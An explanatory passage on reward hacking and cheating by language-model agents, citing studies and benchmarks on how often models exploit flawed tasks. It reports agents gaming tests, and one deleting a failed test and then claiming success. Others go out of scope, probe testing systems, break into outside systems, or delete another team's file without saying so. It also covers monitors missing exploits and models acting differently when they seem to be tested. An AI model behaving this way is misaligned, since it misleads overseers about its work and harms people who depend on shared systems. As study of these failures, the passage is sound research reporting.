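The argument so far assumes that a model will use any exploit it finds. But unlike a simulated walker, a language model can read the instructions, infer what the user wants and decide not to use a flaw that would increase its reward. If it always did so, no rollout would contain the exploit, GRPO could not reinforce it, and an imperfect environment would do little harm. This is probably the most serious objection to the whole argument, because it would make many repairs unnecessary.

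However, the model would have to decline almost every exploit. Suppose it declined 999 of every 1,000 in a run the size of Together AI's, where every task had a flaw. It would still use an exploit about 100 times. On the hardest tasks, each use could get an advantage of about +2.5, which would weaken the model's reluctance where it matters most.

Golechha and colleagues saw reluctance fail in this way. In their first version, they named the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, yet all four learned to use them during training. The instruction stated exactly what the designers wanted, but the reward reinforced other behavior.

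Testing a finished model can show whether it declines to use exploits when its instructions forbid them, but not how it behaved during training.

### Cheating on cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 AISI published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that in each task the model has to hack its way to a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, while staying within set limits. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited, whether or not this succeeded. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

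All five models tried to cheat in some attempts, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets, and probed the testing software for answers. A language model checked the attempts for cheating. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

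AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

To decline an exploit, a model has to recognise that the designers would not want it and then act on that knowledge. AISI found failures at both steps. When asked about their cheating afterwards, models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. Similarly, METR found that o3 recognised in every trial that users wouldn't want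 a particular exploit.

A model that exploits a flaw because it misunderstood the task is less blameworthy, but its result is no more useful. The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that a test's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The model's intent makes no difference in training either, because GRPO reinforces a successful exploit equally whether the model misread the rules or ignored them.

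Clearer instructions greatly reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

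Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. This is much like Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, except that here the block was only an instruction. Four models cheated more when told not to. But the study's 1,518 attempts work out to one per model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under each prompt comes from only 23 attempts, and some of those increases could be chance.

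### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Cybersecurity tasks may encourage cheating because they ask the model to break into things. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to test how often agents cheat on more ordinary jobs. The tracker covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

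| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each of the 25 scenarios counts equally, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The order of the models near the top therefore means little, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to come from a single scenario. To reach 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

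These results support the objection. The best models now leave almost all of the exploits in these scenarios unused. Records of real work also suggest that serious cases are uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

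### What a low rate can hide

A low rate of cheating in a finished model does not show that its training environments were sound. The developers may have penalised exploits or excluded them from training updates without fixing the tests, or later safety training may have taught the model to avoid cheating. Models can also leave flaws in tasks unused. Rajan confirmed exploits in DeepSWE 1.1, for example, but leading models' passing patches were rarely wrong. A different model trained on those tasks might exploit the same flaws far more often.

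A model may also behave better when it seems to be taking a test. In another of the games from IBM and Notre Dame, models learned to behave safely when prompts were written in one style and unsafely when they were in another. A reward-seeking model might likewise avoid cheating in tests because it expects the grader to notice. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still guess that a scenario is a test.

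Some exploits also escape detection. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of hacking on programming problems. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that long research tasks are much harder to check. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of agents at work. The records average 264 commands each, and in a typical record only one command belongs to the exploit. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of exploit commands it found with the share of commands it flagged correctly. If those two rates were equal, the judge would miss about a third of the exploit commands.

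Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to command-line tasks so that software can detect their use automatically. The prompts vary in how much they tell the model about the exploit, so researchers can test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover. But researchers can only plant exploits that somebody has thought of, and a low rate of use on a fixed set of known exploits gives little assurance about new ones.

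OpenAI's models show how much the choice of test matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. In the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, according to Faisal. Yet only four months later, Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios of ordinary work. OpenAI may have improved its training a great deal in that time, but those scenarios may also not show how 1,200 agents behave on a difficult benchmark.

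### Why developers' rates differ so much

Differences in capability may not explain how often models cheated on Gray Swan's test. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. Rogero also describes the evidence on capability as mixed. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for the best Gemini 4 model. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models in each pair differ in capability as well as training.

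Thaman measured exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark also allows a closer comparison between two closely related DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero much more heavily with reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero used exploits far more often on identical tasks. This fits the idea that models learn from rewards to use exploits, but Anthropic and OpenAI also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and their newest models have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. So heavy reinforcement learning does not have to produce a model that often cheats. It is unclear from the published rates whether these companies achieved this by repairing environments, penalising exploits, using inoculation prompts or adding other safety training.
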